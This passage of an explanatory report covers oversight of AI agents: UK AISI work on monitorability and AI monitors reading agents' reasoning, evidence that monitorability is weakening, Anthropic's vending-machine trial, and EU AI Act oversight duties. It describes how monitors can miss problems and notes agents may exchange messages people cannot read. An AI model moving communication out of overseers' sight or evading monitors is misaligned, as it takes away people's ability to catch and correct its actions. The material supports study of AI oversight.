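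Public documents can help people learn what kind of agent they are dealing with. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveys the technical and safety features of agents already in use. A buyer could use a survey like this to compare products, but not to find out what a particular agent did in a particular deal.

Failures are even harder to learn about. Public databases, including one run by the OECD, mostly record harm that has already made the news. Companies have little reason to publish the mistakes they catch themselves, since doing so could damage their reputations. Yet these mistakes are often the most useful for other companies to know about, because they may be about to make the same ones.

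### Whether a monitor can follow an agent

Even with the right records, an overseer may not be able to tell what an agent is doing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) introduces this problem in its *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026. The primer defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, by examining its actions, outputs and other evidence. The aim is to catch mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, ideally early enough to intervene. Monitorability is narrower than observability, which also covers what agents can learn about each other.

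Because people can't keep up with AI agents, one advanced agent now typically monitors another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning about what to do next. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than those that saw only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and the most advanced models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

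This advantage depends on who owns the agent. A company that runs both agents in the server purchase can let its monitor read the reasoning of both. In a marketplace where another company runs the seller, it would normally have only the seller's messages and actions, so its monitor has weaker evidence about the agent the company knows less about. Even if each company monitors its own agent well, both monitors may miss a problem that arises between the two agents.

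An AI monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A monitor built on a different model may help, but it could still make the same mistakes.

A small trial by the AI company Anthropic shows how hard it is to judge such arrangements from one setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the company had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and the business lost money. A later version, with better models and oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The improvement can't be credited to the supervising agent, because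 several things had changed between the two versions. That agent also evidently didn't prevent the losses at the newspaper.

Monitoring may also be getting harder. In May 2026, UK AISI published a report, based partly on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could deteriorate as AI develops. AISI has since tracked the properties that monitoring relies on when it tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Agents may also start exchanging messages that people can't read.

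UK AISI can test models and give advice. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI wants to help the industry agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards, but does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act does impose a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

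- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The *provider*, which supplies the system, must either build oversight measures into it or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if certain risks arise. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that these duties do not clearly oblige the deployer to carry out complex measures that the provider has specified. A court might read the duties more broadly, because deployers must also follow the provider's instructions. If Gardhouse and colleagues are right, the deployer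 has a lighter duty than the provider, even though it is closer to the agent's work.

The server purchase would probably fall outside these rules. Systems count as high-risk if they are safety components of certain products or are intended for listed uses, such as decisions about jobs, education or credit. An agent that screened job applicants would be covered. A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its category depends on its intended purpose.

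The abilities listed in Article 14 suit some systems better than others. Stopping a purchasing agent after it has closed a deal doesn't cancel the order, and reversing the deal requires the seller's cooperation. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified in advance what should trigger it. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a given system, so it doesn't entitle a buyer to look at the seller's records.

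None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A major reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

A separate code of practice covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Signing is voluntary, and 24 providers have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. The code's possible safeguards include incident-monitoring tools and ways to identify agents, similar to what Chan and colleagues proposed, but the code doesn't require companies to adopt them.

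Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that oversight costs money and can defeat the purpose of using an agent. A manager who had to approve every offer in a negotiation might as well conduct it. But less thorough oversight can still be useful. In the server purchase, asking the manager once, just before the agent committed to the final price, would have been enough.
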